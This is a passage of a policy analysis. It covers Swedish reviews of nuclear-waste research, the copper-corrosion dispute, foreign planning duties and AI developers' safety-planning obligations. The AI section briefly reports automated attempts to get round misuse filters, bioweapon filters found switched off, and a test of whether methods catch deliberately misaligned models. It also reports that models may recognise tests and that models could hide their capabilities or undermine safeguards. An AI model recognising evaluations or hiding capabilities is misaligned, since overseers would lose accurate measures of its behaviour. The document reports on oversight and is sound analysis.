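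The lock-in argument explains well why evidence on boreholes remained limited, and SKB's decision not to model them in 1992 directly supports the argument's fourth step. But the argument does not show that boreholes would have been safer. A full research programme might have confirmed that placing thousands of canisters in deep holes was too risky. To find out, reviewers would have had to get the government to require such a programme, or at least the missing safety calculation. Instead they asked SKB for accounts of the alternatives, which SKB provided.

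### The claim that copper corrodes without oxygen

SKB chose copper in 1978, partly because, according to standard chemistry, it reacts with pure water only if the water contains oxygen. Once the oxygen left in the repository has gone, the main threat should be sulphide in the groundwater, which corrodes copper. The copper shell is 50 millimetres thick. *Critical review of the literature on the corrosion of copper by water* (King, 2010), a study for SKB, cites an estimate that less than 5 millimetres would corrode in 100,000 years.

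Gunnar Hultquist of KTH questioned this chemistry in 1986. He kept polished copper strips in a closed flask of distilled water for 1,200 hours, and after about 650 hours a probe above the water began to register hydrogen. He concluded that the copper was taking oxygen from the water itself and releasing hydrogen, a reaction that can be written 2Cu + H₂O → Cu₂O + H₂. The hydrogen and the strips' weight gain both implied a corrosion rate of 0.94 micrometres a year. If that rate stayed constant, the whole shell would corrode away in about 53,000 years.

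The experiment had an obvious weakness, since Hultquist had not removed the air. King calculates that the oxygen in the flask could account for 127 of the 169 milligrams of copper that had reacted, and that a leaking seal could explain the rest. Oxygen would not explain the hydrogen, but Eriksen and colleagues, who repeated the test for SKB, suggested that the probe had drifted. Hultquist's group later accepted that its readings could be wrong.

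Eriksen and colleagues found no hydrogen, and neither did Simpson and Schenk in a test for the Swiss waste organisation Nagra. Hultquist and colleagues answered in 1989 that the reaction stops when a little hydrogen builds up, so it continues only if the gas can escape. They put copper and water in glass tubes and sealed some with palladium, which lets hydrogen through, and others with platinum, which does not. After 3,000 hours the oxide on the copper was five to six times thicker in the palladium tubes. A failed seal could have caused the same difference. When Möller repeated the test for two years, in a study SKI published in 1995, the two kinds of tube gave similar results.

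The question then received little attention until 2007, even though SKB submitted Fud 98, Fud 2001 and Fud 2004 for review in those years. Peter Szakálos, Hultquist and colleagues revived it with a new experiment. They let the gas pass through a palladium membrane into an empty chamber and measured it there, without the disputed probe. They again found hydrogen and suggested that the copper was forming a previously unknown compound.

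### Repeating the experiment

SSM first asked outside experts to assess the claim. Their report, *A review of evidence for corrosion of copper by water* (2009), recommended an independent experiment. Other sceptical corrosion specialists also wanted a third party to do the research.

King wrote in December 2010 that no other researchers had reproduced the result. Eleven months later SSM published a partial reproduction, *Evolution of hydrogen by copper in ultrapure water without dissolved oxygen* (Becker and Hermansson, 2011). Becker and Hermansson used equipment much like that of the KTH group. They ran the test twice with copper foil and once with platinum foil of the same area, and detected hydrogen only with the copper. SSM called corrosion the most obvious explanation, but warned that the test did not show how a canister would behave in a repository, where clay and groundwater also affect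 the copper.

That experiment also left questions open. The researchers found less hydrogen than the amount of copper dissolved in the water would imply, and the water contained other, unexpected metals. Leaks had forced them to cut the planned programme considerably, and a single run with platinum is a weak control.

SKB commissioned its own test from chemists at Uppsala University. In *Corrosion of copper in ultrapure water*, Boman, Ottosson and colleagues (2014) used copper that was 99.9999 per cent pure and worked in a sealed box filled with nitrogen. They measured the gas from one vessel with copper and two without. All three produced hydrogen in much the same way, which suggested that the vessels' steel was a source. They also examined copper from other vessels after one, three and six months, and found no copper oxide using a method that could detect less than a single layer of atoms.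 They concluded that the corrosion rate was probably below one nanometre a year.

A Finnish test showed an even clearer mismatch between the hydrogen detected and the corrosion found on the copper. In *Copper corrosion experiments under anoxic conditions*, the research centre VTT reported on copper that had spent 746 days in oxygen-free water. If the hydrogen had come from the copper, the oxide layer should have been 200 nanometres thick, but it measured 6 nanometres. The vessel had lost weight, so water may have leaked out and corroded the steel around it.

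| Test | Done by or for | Set-up | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hultquist, 1986 | KTH group | Closed flask at 24 °C for 1,200 hours, with air in the water | Hydrogen; about 940 nanometres of copper a year |
| Simpson and Schenk, 1987 | Nagra | Groundwater and salt solution at 50 and 80 °C, with most oxygen removed | No hydrogen; could detect corrosion of 3 nanometres a year |
| Eriksen and colleagues, 1988 | SKB | Distilled water for 61 days, with most oxygen removed | No hydrogen |
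| Möller, 1995 | SKI | Sealed tubes at 50 °C for two years | No oxide growth after the first year |
| Szakálos and colleagues, 2007 | KTH group | Palladium membrane, 8 to 85 °C, up to 2,300 hours | Hydrogen; about 250 nanometres of copper a year |
| Becker and Hermansson, 2011 | SSM and a Finnish programme | Palladium membrane, copper and platinum foil | Hydrogen with copper only |
| Boman and colleagues, 2014 | SKB | Palladium membrane, 50 °C, up to six months | Hydrogen with and without copper; probably below 1 nanometre a year |
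| VTT | SKB | Oxygen-free water for 746 days | Hydrogen, but an oxide layer of only 6 nanometres |

The results do not split consistently by funder, since SKI published a negative result and SSM published a positive one. Measurements of the copper itself seem to be better evidence than measurements of hydrogen, because hydrogen can come from a steel vessel, whereas an oxide layer on copper has to come from the copper. The copper measurements make the high corrosion rates reported in 1986 and 2007 unlikely for pure copper in pure water.

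The dispute continued. The KTH group ran a longer test, lasting up to 19,000 hours (more than two years). In *Corrosion of copper in distilled water without O2*, Hultquist, Graham and colleagues reported that hydrogen had penetrated deep into the metal, where it might weaken it. SSM had published an account of this work as *Corrosion of copper in distilled water without molecular oxygen* (2013), with the caution that contact with air after the test could have altered the surfaces. Further measurements followed at the nuclear research company Studsvik, which reused the equipment from SSM's test for *Additional measurements regarding corrosion of copper in oxygen free environment* (2014), and in Uppsala, where *Copper in ultrapure water* (2015) examined the hydrogen pressure again.

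King argues that even if the reaction were real, it would not matter to SKB, because conditions in a repository are different and the reaction would soon stop. His calculations already assume that sulphide does more than 95 per cent of the damage. This answers the original claim well, but it makes the behaviour of copper in sulphide-bearing groundwater more important, and the later dispute is largely about that.

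### Who made SKB do more research on copper

Outside researchers did the most to start this work. Boman and colleagues write that SKB commissioned the Uppsala study because of the controversial results. SSM's test at Studsvik copied the KTH group's apparatus and was meant to support a scientific review of KBS-3 as a whole. SSM paid for the test from its research budget, so it did not depend on the Fud procedure or SKB's consent.

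The Fud reviews contributed less. Reviewers asked for more work on copper corrosion, but the government's known requirements never included an experiment on it. After Fud 2022, MKG looked to licensing as well as the Fud process, and wanted SSM to be much more active on research questions in its step-by-step review of the repository.

The court applied the strongest formal pressure. Before its hearings in 2017, a KTH team led by Christofer Leygraf submitted results on the corrosion of copper and iron, according to Milkas. In January 2018 the court accepted the site, the rock, the clay and the environmental impact assessment, but not the evidence on the canister. It raised questions about reactions in oxygen-free water, pitting and cracking caused by sulphide, hydrogen embrittlement, and the effect of radiation on these processes. SKB's managing director, Eva Halldén, conceded in a press release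 issued the same day, *The Land and Environment Court’s statement in the environmental licensing process*, that SKB had not been able to fully answer the court's questions about the canister.

SKB submitted new evidence in 2019. In its comments on Fud 2025, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences wrote that years of criticism about copper had led to an extensive research programme since 2019. The timing suggests that the court's opinion mattered a great deal, though it may have expanded and sped up work already under way. SKB said in 2018 that it was already preparing more detailed accounts of the same issues for the step-by-step review under the Nuclear Activities Act.

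Outside researchers probably did the most to expand the research, because without them the regulator would have had no disputed result to test and the court would have had much less reason to hesitate. The court did the most to turn their questions into demands that SKB could not postpone until the next programme. Similar questions then became part of the 2022 licence.

### What SSM still asked for in 2026

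The dispute has since moved beyond pure water. In 2023 Yue and colleagues at KTH reported that corrosive substances can penetrate copper. SKB's experts objected that penetration would slow with depth and so remain marginal even over very long periods. Strålsäkerhetsmyndigheten thought these objections might be substantial, but noted that they rested on experiments SKB had not had access to. It therefore considered it important for SKB to do a corresponding study of its own.

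KTH made a stronger complaint to SSM. It said its own research showed copper to be an unsatisfactory long-term canister material, and that none of the new studies in Fud 2025 related to these findings. SSM did not accept the conclusion. It found SKB's corrosion research generally well balanced, and saw no grounds in the remaining uncertainties for doubting that the canisters would protect the fuel. It still wanted the experiment, because SKB expects the copper to contain the fuel completely for more than a million years.

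SSM's other main request dated back further, to its review of Fud 2019. It had asked SKB to run radiation experiments on copper with the same composition as the canisters, and to study the combined effects of intense radiation, water and high temperature. After Fud 2022 it proposed studying radiation and sulphide corrosion acting together. In Fud 2025 SKB planned to use the canisters' phosphorus-alloyed copper in its radiation studies, which met part of the first request, but it was still only considering whether to irradiate samples in water. SSM replied that this work was at least as important as a study SKB had definitely planned, on whether radiation produces nitrogen compounds that could crack the copper.

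These requests were comments, and SSM did not propose to make either a condition. It also declined to assess SKB's work on the design and manufacture of the canister, to avoid prejudging its decision on the repository's safety report. In that separate licensing case, SKB told SSM that it was making a major design change and would no longer use cast iron for the canister's insert. Fud 2025 still described research on the cast-iron insert. SSM saw no point in reviewing that research and asked SKB to report on the new material next time.

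### Whether a review can make a company test its main assumption

A review every three years seems unlikely to do this on its own. It can keep a question under discussion, and the requests on radiation show that SSM returns to a subject when SKB's answer is incomplete. But six years after the first of those requests, SKB was still considering the most important part. On boreholes, SKB could satisfy a general request by updating a comparison it had already made.

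The two disputes went differently largely because the tests differed in cost. Hultquist needed copper strips, a flask and a probe to challenge SKB, and SSM could pay another laboratory to check the result. Nobody outside the industry could drill a 4-kilometre hole and lower canisters into it, so SKB remained the only organisation with the money to produce the missing evidence. A regulator with a research budget can test some of a company's assumptions itself. When a test is too expensive, the regulator needs a government condition that names the experiment or calculation, or a licence that the company cannot get without doing that work.

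Fud 2028 will show whether SKB has run its own version of the Yue experiment. SSM's request was specific, and until then SKB had answered the experiment's findings with arguments instead of a test. A new study would be unusually good evidence that SSM's review influenced SKB's research, although SKB's duties under the 2022 licence could also explain it.

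## Similar duties abroad and the measured effects of compulsory planning

Even in a well-documented case such as SR 97, there is some doubt about what SKB would have done without the Fud reviews. Other countries show what happens when the state imposes a different duty. The closest evidence on the effect of having no duty comes from American factories that use toxic chemicals, because some states required them to write plans and others did not.

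### Five versions of the duty

| | Who writes the plan | Who examines it | How often | What the state can demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | SKB, for the reactor owners | SSM, after a consultation; the government decides | Every three years | Conditions on further research; supplements |
| Finland | The companies that produce the waste | The economic affairs ministry, with the regulator's opinion | Every three years, plus a yearly report | Deadlines; a new plan at any time; transfer of the waste to the state |
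| Switzerland | Nagra, for the waste producers | Two agencies and an expert commission; the government decides | Every five years | Conditions, including research on named topics |
| France | The state | Parliament's science and technology office | Every five years, formerly three | Studies from named organisations by set dates |
| EU directive | Each member state | The European Commission receives reports | Reports every three years | Nothing directly from companies |

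Finland's duty is the most similar to Sweden's. Its Nuclear Energy Act, available in English on the official legal database Finlex, requires companies that produce nuclear waste to present a plan every three years, with a general outline for the next six. The accompanying decree, also on Finlex, sets the deadline at the end of September, as in Sweden. The companies must describe the state of their research and give a detailed plan for three years, compared with six in Sweden. They also report on their work every March.

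The Finnish state has stronger powers when work falls behind. It sets the principles the companies must follow, which must include a deadline for the waste work. If a company substantially misses the confirmed timetable and the government concludes that the company cannot do the job, the government must transfer the waste to the state or a state-controlled company. SSM has no comparable deadline to cite when SKB postpones work on SFL. But taking over a company's waste would be a drastic response to one missing experiment, so the power probably does more to keep the work on schedule than to shape the content of the research. These rules may change, since a 2026 bill in the Finnish Parliament would replace the whole Act.

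In Switzerland, the waste producers' joint company, Nagra, writes their programme. The Federal Council's report to parliament, *Bericht über das Entsorgungsprogramm 2021 der Entsorgungspflichtigen* (2023), describes the review. The nuclear safety inspectorate, ENSI, examines the technical parts, and the energy office examines the financing and public information. A separate expert commission, KNS, can comment on ENSI's assessment before the Federal Council decides. The Swiss state is also one of the waste producers, because it is responsible for waste from medicine, industry and research. The Federal Council therefore approves a programme that Nagra has written partly on the state's behalf.

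In France, parliament chose the main lines of research itself. A 1991 Act ordered fifteen years of work on three options: transmutation, deep disposal and long-term storage. A 2006 Act created the national plan for radioactive materials and waste. The 1991 Act visibly affected research. Work on transmutation continued while the national waste agency, Andra, built an underground laboratory at Bure to study deep disposal. In Sweden, by contrast, SKB answered requests about deep boreholes mostly with desk studies. But much French nuclear research is done by state organisations, which the government could have directed without such a law.

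The EU's 2011 directive on nuclear waste, 2011/70/Euratom, puts the planning duty on governments. Each member state must have a national programme for its spent fuel and radioactive waste and report to the Commission on how it is implementing the directive. In Finland the economic affairs ministry and the regulator draw up the programme, which must list the research needed to carry it out. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Finland publishes draft programme on used fuel and radwaste management*, the two bodies also asked companies and citizens for comments.

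A state can meet this duty without starting any new research. The UK government's *United Kingdom's National Report on Compliance with European Council Directive (2011/70/Euratom)* (2015), written when the country was still an EU member, describes a programme made up of existing strategies, plans and approaches. The government wrote a "lead document" to guide readers through them. They included the strategy of the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority, the public body responsible for 17 of the country's 19 historical nuclear sites. The Authority already had to revise this strategy at least every five years. Such a guide makes gaps easier to see, but it changes research only if someone acts on them.

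### What the Swiss conditions changed

The Swiss decisions give the best foreign evidence on research, because the government sets detailed conditions and later publishes a verdict on each. The law requires a waste programme to cover topics from the types of waste to the financing, but not a research plan. When the government approved Nagra's first programme in August 2013, it required a research plan with the next one.

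The Swiss Federal Council's decision on the next programme (2018) also specified some of the plan's content. The plan had to cover the long-term stability of spent fuel in interim storage, the geological development of a particular rift near Lake Constance, and the role of cement minerals in stabilising iron. It also had to explain how Nagra would deal with open questions. ENSI found in 2018 that Nagra had not met this last requirement. SKB passed all four comparable checks, perhaps because its conditions were less demanding.

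The government then made the requirement more precise by having Nagra list every important open question, say how and when it would answer each one, and explain what would happen if it failed. The Swiss Federal Council's *Verfügung des Schweizerischen Bundesrats zum Entsorgungsprogramm 2021 der Entsorgungspflichtigen* (2023) shows that Nagra responded with timetables running to 2060. ENSI found the response incomplete because the only consequence of failure Nagra mentioned was a delay in licensing. The government kept the requirement for the 2026 programme.

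Part of this condition came from KNS, which had recommended in 2018 that Nagra explain the consequences of missing its targets. The Swedish government, by contrast, told SKB only to consider the Nuclear Waste Council's comments on Fud 2022. Switzerland also still has KNS as a second reviewer. Its *Entsorgungsprogramm 2021* gives a verdict on each of the earlier conditions, so ENSI is not the only judge of whether Nagra has complied.

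The clearest change was in the timing of research. Nagra's first programme had allowed one year for doing experiments in an underground laboratory, evaluating them and preparing the application to build the repository for low- and intermediate-level waste. In 2013 the government told Nagra to explain how the results could be ready in time for the application. Its next programme, in 2016, allowed five years, which ENSI accepted as plausible. Nagra might have found this weakness in the schedule anyway as its plans became more detailed, and a longer period in a plan doesn't guarantee better experiments.

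The evidence on fuel ageing is similar. In 2018 ENSI asked for research on ageing and dry storage beyond what Nagra had planned, and the government required Nagra to take the subject into account. Nagra's plan three years later covered existing knowledge and future work, and ENSI was satisfied. The requirement probably influenced the plan, but ENSI's assessment does not show which experiments Nagra would have left out without it.

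Nagra did not use its right to comment on the proposed conditions in either 2018 or 2023, which suggests that it found them tolerable. In 2023 it also met ENSI and the energy office to agree on a revised condition about underground investigations. Conditions that a company has helped to write may be more practical, but they are less likely to make it do research it strongly opposes.

In 2018 ENSI wanted Nagra to report what had happened to each project in its previous plan, including experiments that had failed or been abandoned. The government required the results but left out the wording about failure, and ENSI repeated its request in 2023. Such a rule would help outsiders check any research programme. Without it, a company can drop an unsuccessful experiment from its next plan, and readers have to compare the two documents to notice.

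### Why these countries prove little about cause

Finland and Sweden have almost the same duty to plan every three years, so that duty can't explain why Finland is much closer to burying spent fuel. Finland's waste company, Posiva, applied for an operating licence in December 2021. According to World Nuclear News' *Finnish regulator gives positive decision on used fuel repository*, the regulator has found that the project meets the safety requirements for the licence. In Sweden, SKB has been waiting for permission to excavate.

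Finland's deadlines might explain why its project moved faster than Sweden's, but so might other parts of the Finnish system. The government must decide early on that a large nuclear project is good for society as a whole. The host municipality must support the project, and parliament can overturn the government's decision. This settles much of the politics before the company applies to build. Sweden has no identical step, and its project also faced a long court dispute over copper.

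Switzerland's project is also at an earlier stage than Sweden's. Nagra announced its chosen site only in September 2022 and expects to open the repository for high-level waste in 2060, so its reviewers have more unfinished research to influence than SSM has on KBS-3. The greater detail of the Swiss conditions may come from the rules, the project's earlier stage or different habits in government. Only a handful of countries can be compared, and the differences between them outnumber the countries, so several explanations will fit any pattern.

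The countries are not independent tests either. Finland's Posiva also uses the KBS-3 method, so research prompted by a Swedish review may benefit both companies. Since 2011 the directive has also required every EU member state to have a national programme, so no member state without a planning duty remains for comparison.

Governments also choose their own rules, so a country that takes nuclear waste seriously may both adopt a demanding review and pay for good research. The two would then occur together even if the review had no effect. Finland, for example, has a research fund separate from the companies' three-yearly plans. Finland's Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment (2024) reported that the fund collected about 7.8 million euros in 2023 and allocated about 8 million to projects on nuclear safety and waste. If Finnish waste research is impressive, it would be hard to separate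 the effect of the plans from that of the money.

Praise from abroad also can't be credited to the Fud reviews alone. International reviewers have called Sweden's spent fuel programme a good practice, which Regeringskansliet attributes to the programme's mature concept and a siting process that involved all the stakeholders. The Fud reviews may have contributed to both, but so did local protesters and municipalities.

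### When a duty to plan should work

Lawmakers in other fields have used compulsory planning often enough for researchers to develop a theory of it. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) gives that name to rules that require a firm to analyse a hazard and plan how to control it, but let the firm choose the solution. By contrast, a technology standard specifies the equipment or method a firm must use, and a performance standard sets a result it must achieve, such as a maximum level of emissions.

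Which of these will work best depends on how easily the regulator can measure results and how similar the firms are.

| | Firms are alike and their technology is stable | Firms differ or their technology changes |
|---|---|---|
| Results are cheap to measure | A technology or performance standard can work | A performance standard can work |
| Results are costly to measure | A technology standard can work | Management-based regulation has its strongest case |

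The theory behind compulsory planning assumes that firms usually know more than the regulator about their own risks and how to reduce them. But firms may not use this knowledge for the public's benefit. They may not even look for improvements that would save them money, because searching costs money too. A duty to plan forces them to search. Coglianese and Lazer warn, however, that firms will probably not carry out costly plans unless the regulator can make them take the public goal seriously.

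American food safety rules require a meat processor to list the hazards at each stage of production, find the points where it can control them, set limits and record whether it keeps to them. Inspectors don't have to approve the plan in advance, but they can read the records and take their own samples. Rules on chemical accidents are similar, and inspectors can visit a factory unannounced to check whether it has followed its own plan.

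Massachusetts's law on toxic chemicals requires less. Large users must study how chemicals move through their factories and plan how to use less, and a planner authorised by the state must certify the plan. But the law doesn't make the firm carry out the plan, and the public can't read it. A factory could therefore comply without changing anything, and the law's supporters have to hope that managers will act on what they learn.

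SKB fits part of the theory very well. No regulator can measure whether a repository will be safe in 100,000 years, and SKB knows its canisters and rock better than the state does. But the owners have a single waste company, so Sweden doesn't need a rule flexible enough to suit thousands of different firms. SSM could in principle study SKB closely enough to tell it which experiments to run. The case for leaving the choice of experiments to SKB therefore rests on its knowledge and on how much the research changes over time.

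### What happened when states made factories plan

In the 1990s, 14 American states adopted planning laws for toxic chemicals, which required plants to review their production and set goals and procedures for reducing risk. Because other states had no such law, Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, could test the theory by comparing plants that had to plan with plants that did not. Bennear followed both groups over time, using data on just over 31,000 manufacturing plants.

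The method compares changes in releases rather than their levels. In an invented example, releases fall by 30 per cent at plants with a planning duty and by 20 per cent at the others. The 20 per cent fall estimates what would have happened without the law, because both groups experienced the same national economy and federal rules. Only the difference of ten percentage points would count as the law's effect.

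Bennear found that the total pounds of toxic chemicals released fell more at plants that were required to plan. These plants were also more likely to act to reduce pollution at its source, which makes the first result more convincing, because a duty to study production should lead to changes in production. But a study of so many plants can detect even a modest effect, so the finding is stronger evidence that planning helped than that it helped a lot.

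The effect of a recurring planning duty may shrink over time. In its first plan, a factory may find the easiest savings, such as fixing a leaking valve or dropping a solvent it doesn't need, which leaves fewer for later plans. An average over a law's first years could then overstate what the fifth or tenth plan achieves. SKB has now written fourteen regular programmes, so the question for Sweden is mostly how much the later ones achieve.

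A state that adopts a planning law may also have stricter inspectors or more active environmental groups, so its factories might have improved faster even without the law. Comparing changes removes differences between states that stay constant, but not a trend already under way in the states that adopted the laws.

*The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* addresses part of this problem by comparing when states adopted their programmes and what features those programmes had. If releases fall after each state's adoption, a single national event is less likely to be the cause. The study found strong evidence that such programmes can affect pollution, and that the federal Pollution Prevention Act of 1990 had a significant effect on toxic releases. The federal result is harder to interpret because the Act applied in every state at once. The study also covers voluntary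 programmes, so it does not isolate the effect of compulsion.

Both studies rely on the releases that factories report. The working paper version of the later study notes that closer monitoring could raise or lower the reported figures, depending on how well regulators can check them. A plant that starts measuring properly may discover releases it had missed, so its figures rise although its pollution has not. Another may learn to calculate its releases in a way that lowers its figures. Bennear also examined whether plants reported fewer chemicals, because a shorter list can mean cleaner production or just less reporting.

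Plants with no legal duty to plan may have planned anyway. *Management-Based Strategies* (Coglianese and Nash 2006) describes Responsible Care, a chemical industry programme that requires managers to assess accident risks, write emergency plans and train their staff. If similar private programmes led some of the comparison plants to plan for pollution, the statistics measure what a law adds to voluntary planning. That comparison is closer to the Swedish case, because SKB would certainly plan its research in some form without the Nuclear Activities Act.

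### Why research is different from emissions

A factory can count the pounds of a chemical it releases, but research has no comparable unit. A count of experiments would reward SKB for splitting one study into three, and a count of solved problems would reward it for choosing easy ones. A good study may even reveal more uncertainty, as research on copper sometimes did. The theory recommends compulsory planning where results are hard to measure, but the statistical evidence comes from a field where they are fairly easy to measure, so it tests the idea under easier conditions than SSM faces.

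Managers also have different reasons to act on what they find. Using less of a toxic chemical can save money on materials, so a plan may reveal a change that benefits both the firm and its neighbours. Reducing emissions also rarely requires a firm to question the factory's purpose. Some of SKB's research similarly serves the company's own interests by preventing delays in licensing. But an experiment that might discredit copper canisters could undo decades of SKB's work, and a duty to plan doesn't remove the temptation to leave it out.

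The benefits of research also take longer to appear. A factory can change a process and report lower releases the following year. A corrosion experiment may run for several years, and its findings may matter only when SKB applies for a licence a decade later. By then, many other demands could have produced the same result.

The American evidence points to an effect that the Swedish cases would not show. The Massachusetts law relies on managers learning from their own analysis, without demands from an outside reviewer. Writing a Fud programme could change SKB's research in the same way, before SSM reads it. An engineer who has to explain how six years of experiments fit together may notice a gap and fill it.

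This effect is probably smaller at SKB than at many factories. A plant manager may never have studied the plant's use of solvents until a state law required it, whereas research planning is central to SKB's work and it has specialists to do it. Compulsory planning is most likely to help with subjects that SKB has little reason to hurry with, such as SFL. But SKB's repeated wording on SFL suggests that having to rewrite the plan produced little new thinking there.

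## What AI developers must now plan, publish and submit

SKB has to tell the state which safety questions it will study over the next six years. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, also have to publish and submit a lot of safety information, but most of it describes models they have already built. Little of it covers which safety problems they are researching, with what resources and on what schedule.

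Safety research includes work on getting a model to pursue the aims its developers intend (alignment), understanding what happens inside it (interpretability), and stopping people from misusing or stealing it. Precautions that work for today's model may fail for the next one, so a developer could follow every rule about its current models and still neglect research it will soon need.

### What the laws require

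The European rules are the most detailed. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes if training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. Under the code, a provider writes a framework for assessing and reducing severe risks, gives it to the European Commission's AI Office, and reassesses it at least once a year. The provider also submits a report on each model's risks and safeguards.

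Two of the code's requirements come close to covering research. Developers must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level any of their models has reached, and describe the safeguards they would need at each level. If a safeguard doesn't exist yet, the developer need not say who will invent it or by when. Management must also make sure that the people responsible for managing risk have suitable staff, money and computing power, but the code sets no minimum for research.

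Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties on these models. It can order a developer to reduce a serious risk, and can restrict or withdraw the model. Complying with such an order might require new research, but the order would concern the risk from a particular model. Unlike the Swedish government, the Commission cannot attach conditions to a research plan.

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, after the governor had vetoed a stricter bill, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). An analysis for the California State Assembly described SB 53 as a "very light-touch approach" based on transparency. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB 53* lists four main duties: publish a safety framework, publish a report before releasing a new frontier model, send risk assessments to the state's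 Office of Emergency Services, and report serious incidents to the same office. Large developers must update the framework every year (ZwillGen, 2025). They submit the risk assessments as summaries, which, according to CalMatters, cover catastrophic risk from a developer's internal use of its models.

Under SB 53, a large developer that breaks its own framework risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The penalty makes the law stricter than a duty only to publish, but it also gives developers a reason to keep research goals out of the framework. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, deals with SB 53 in a separate compliance document and puts its research goals in a voluntary one. It says in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that it does this so the voluntary policy can concentrate on the most serious risks.

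New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would bring it closer to California's law, and the amended Act imposes much the same duties as that law. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers, who must report a serious incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

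| | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What developers produce | Framework; report on each model; incident reports | Framework; report on each new model; summaries of risk from internal use; incident reports | Much the same as in California |
| Who receives it | The AI Office; the public gets summaries where needed | The public; the Office of Emergency Services | The public; the new state office |
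| How often | Framework reassessed yearly; reports on the most capable models updated at least every six months | Framework updated yearly; summaries every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule | Much the same as in California |
| Can the authority require different research? | No, but it can order a developer to reduce a model's risk | No | No |

### Anthropic's roadmap

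Anthropic's voluntary policy comes closer to a research programme than any of these laws. Since February 2026 it has required the company to maintain a public list of safety goals, most with target dates. The *Frontier Safety Roadmap* covers security, safeguards against misuse, alignment and public policy. The company also publishes an archive, *Previous goals*, which gives the original wording of changed or dropped goals and the reasons for each change.

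| Goal | Target date | Position on 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Find ways round its own misuse filters better than outside participants can | 1 January 2027 | Completed early |
| Prototype very high security and a way to verify which model produced an output | 30 September 2026; part of it originally 15 May | Broadly completed, with little work on physical security |
| Report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Completed; no follow-up goal |
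| Check that Claude's training and behaviour match its published principles | 1 October 2026 | Retired; no replacement yet |
| Investigate attacks automatically | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Record and monitor all critical AI development inside the company | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Strengthen security across the company | 1 July 2027 | Open |

Anthropic had said in advance that meeting the first goal meant doing better than its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find ways round its filters on biological and chemical weapons. It compared an automated system with the best human submissions on eight questions for each of three generations of the biological weapons filters. The system did better in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied in the other. It took one or two days, while the bounties had taken weeks or months. Anthropic graded itself, but its criterion was specific enough for readers to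 see what success meant.

The alignment goal went less well. Anthropic had planned to check a representative sample of its training data against the "constitution", the document that describes how Claude should behave. It did this at first, found nothing that its existing reviews had missed, and stopped doing it routinely. It had also planned to test its alignment arguments thoroughly, for instance by checking whether its methods could catch models that researchers had deliberately made misaligned. It did some of this testing, but less than planned. It retired the goal eighteen days after the target date, while it considered which alignment goals would be most effective.

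Anthropic did not need anyone outside the company to agree before it dropped the check, though dropping a check that finds nothing may be sensible. Alignment is now the only main area in the roadmap without a dated goal. Anthropic also writes in the roadmap that AI systems could plausibly automate the work of large teams of researchers, including AI researchers, as soon as early 2027.

In October, the roadmap's most distant target was less than nine months away, and the public version gives no budgets or staff numbers. Anthropic redacts some of the text, though its full-time employees, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a governance body, can read all of it. The policy calls the goals "not hard commitments", and the main penalty for missing one is embarrassment. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic itself thinks falling short would "reflect poorly" on the company.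 Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, makes a more general objection to the policy. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he complains that Anthropic promises good arguments for its decisions but judges for itself whether they are good.

Anthropic can change its rules as well as its goals. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished a round of model tests three days after the deadline in its policy. It then lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six, partly to avoid rushed tests, according to its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The disclosure was candid and the reason was plausible, but an outside reviewer could have asked the company to add staff instead of extending the interval.

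### Periodic risk reports

Anthropic must also publish a report every three to six months covering the risks of its models, changes to the roadmap and any goals the company missed. An external review is compulsory only if the report covers a model that can largely automate or greatly speed up AI research and if the public version leaves out information that readers need to judge the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for a review in other cases. Reviewers publish their findings, including recommendations for reducing risk, subject only to confidentiality restrictions. Anthropic does not have to follow the recommendations.

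Anthropic's August 2026 report shows that periodic reporting can bring bad news into the open. According to *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026), the company disclosed that its bioweapon filters had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors, and it downgraded a verdict from its February report. The filters were an existing safeguard, so the disclosure is evidence about supervision more than about research.

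In its list of limitations, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and that some forms of misalignment may be harder to find than it expects. Each of these could start a research project, but Anthropic's policy requires only an outline of its plans for monitoring and reducing the risks, not a timetable like Nagra's for each open question.

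Anthropic has also begun to assess its progress towards its mission each year. One part of its *Public Benefit Report* (2026) is about solving the technical problems of AI safety, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust adds a commentary at the end.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework mainly covers when a model needs stronger safeguards. It sets thresholds for abilities such as helping to make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks and improving AI itself. It also lists some research categories, including a model's ability to hide what it can do or to undermine safeguards, where OpenAI first wants to understand the threat better and measure it. The list doesn't specify deadlines or resources for this research.

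Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, whose third version dates from September 2025, likewise ties safeguards to capability thresholds. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah and colleagues, 2025), a long paper by DeepMind researchers, is closer to a research programme. It describes how they plan to prevent misuse and misalignment, and a specialist could use it to look for important problems that DeepMind is neglecting. But it has no timetable, and DeepMind has no duty to report what became of each line of work.

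The difficulty of scheduling research can explain at most part of why these documents have so few dates, because OpenAI has set target dates for its research on capabilities. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced internal goals of an automated AI "research intern" by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028.

### The promise of a fifth of OpenAI's computing power

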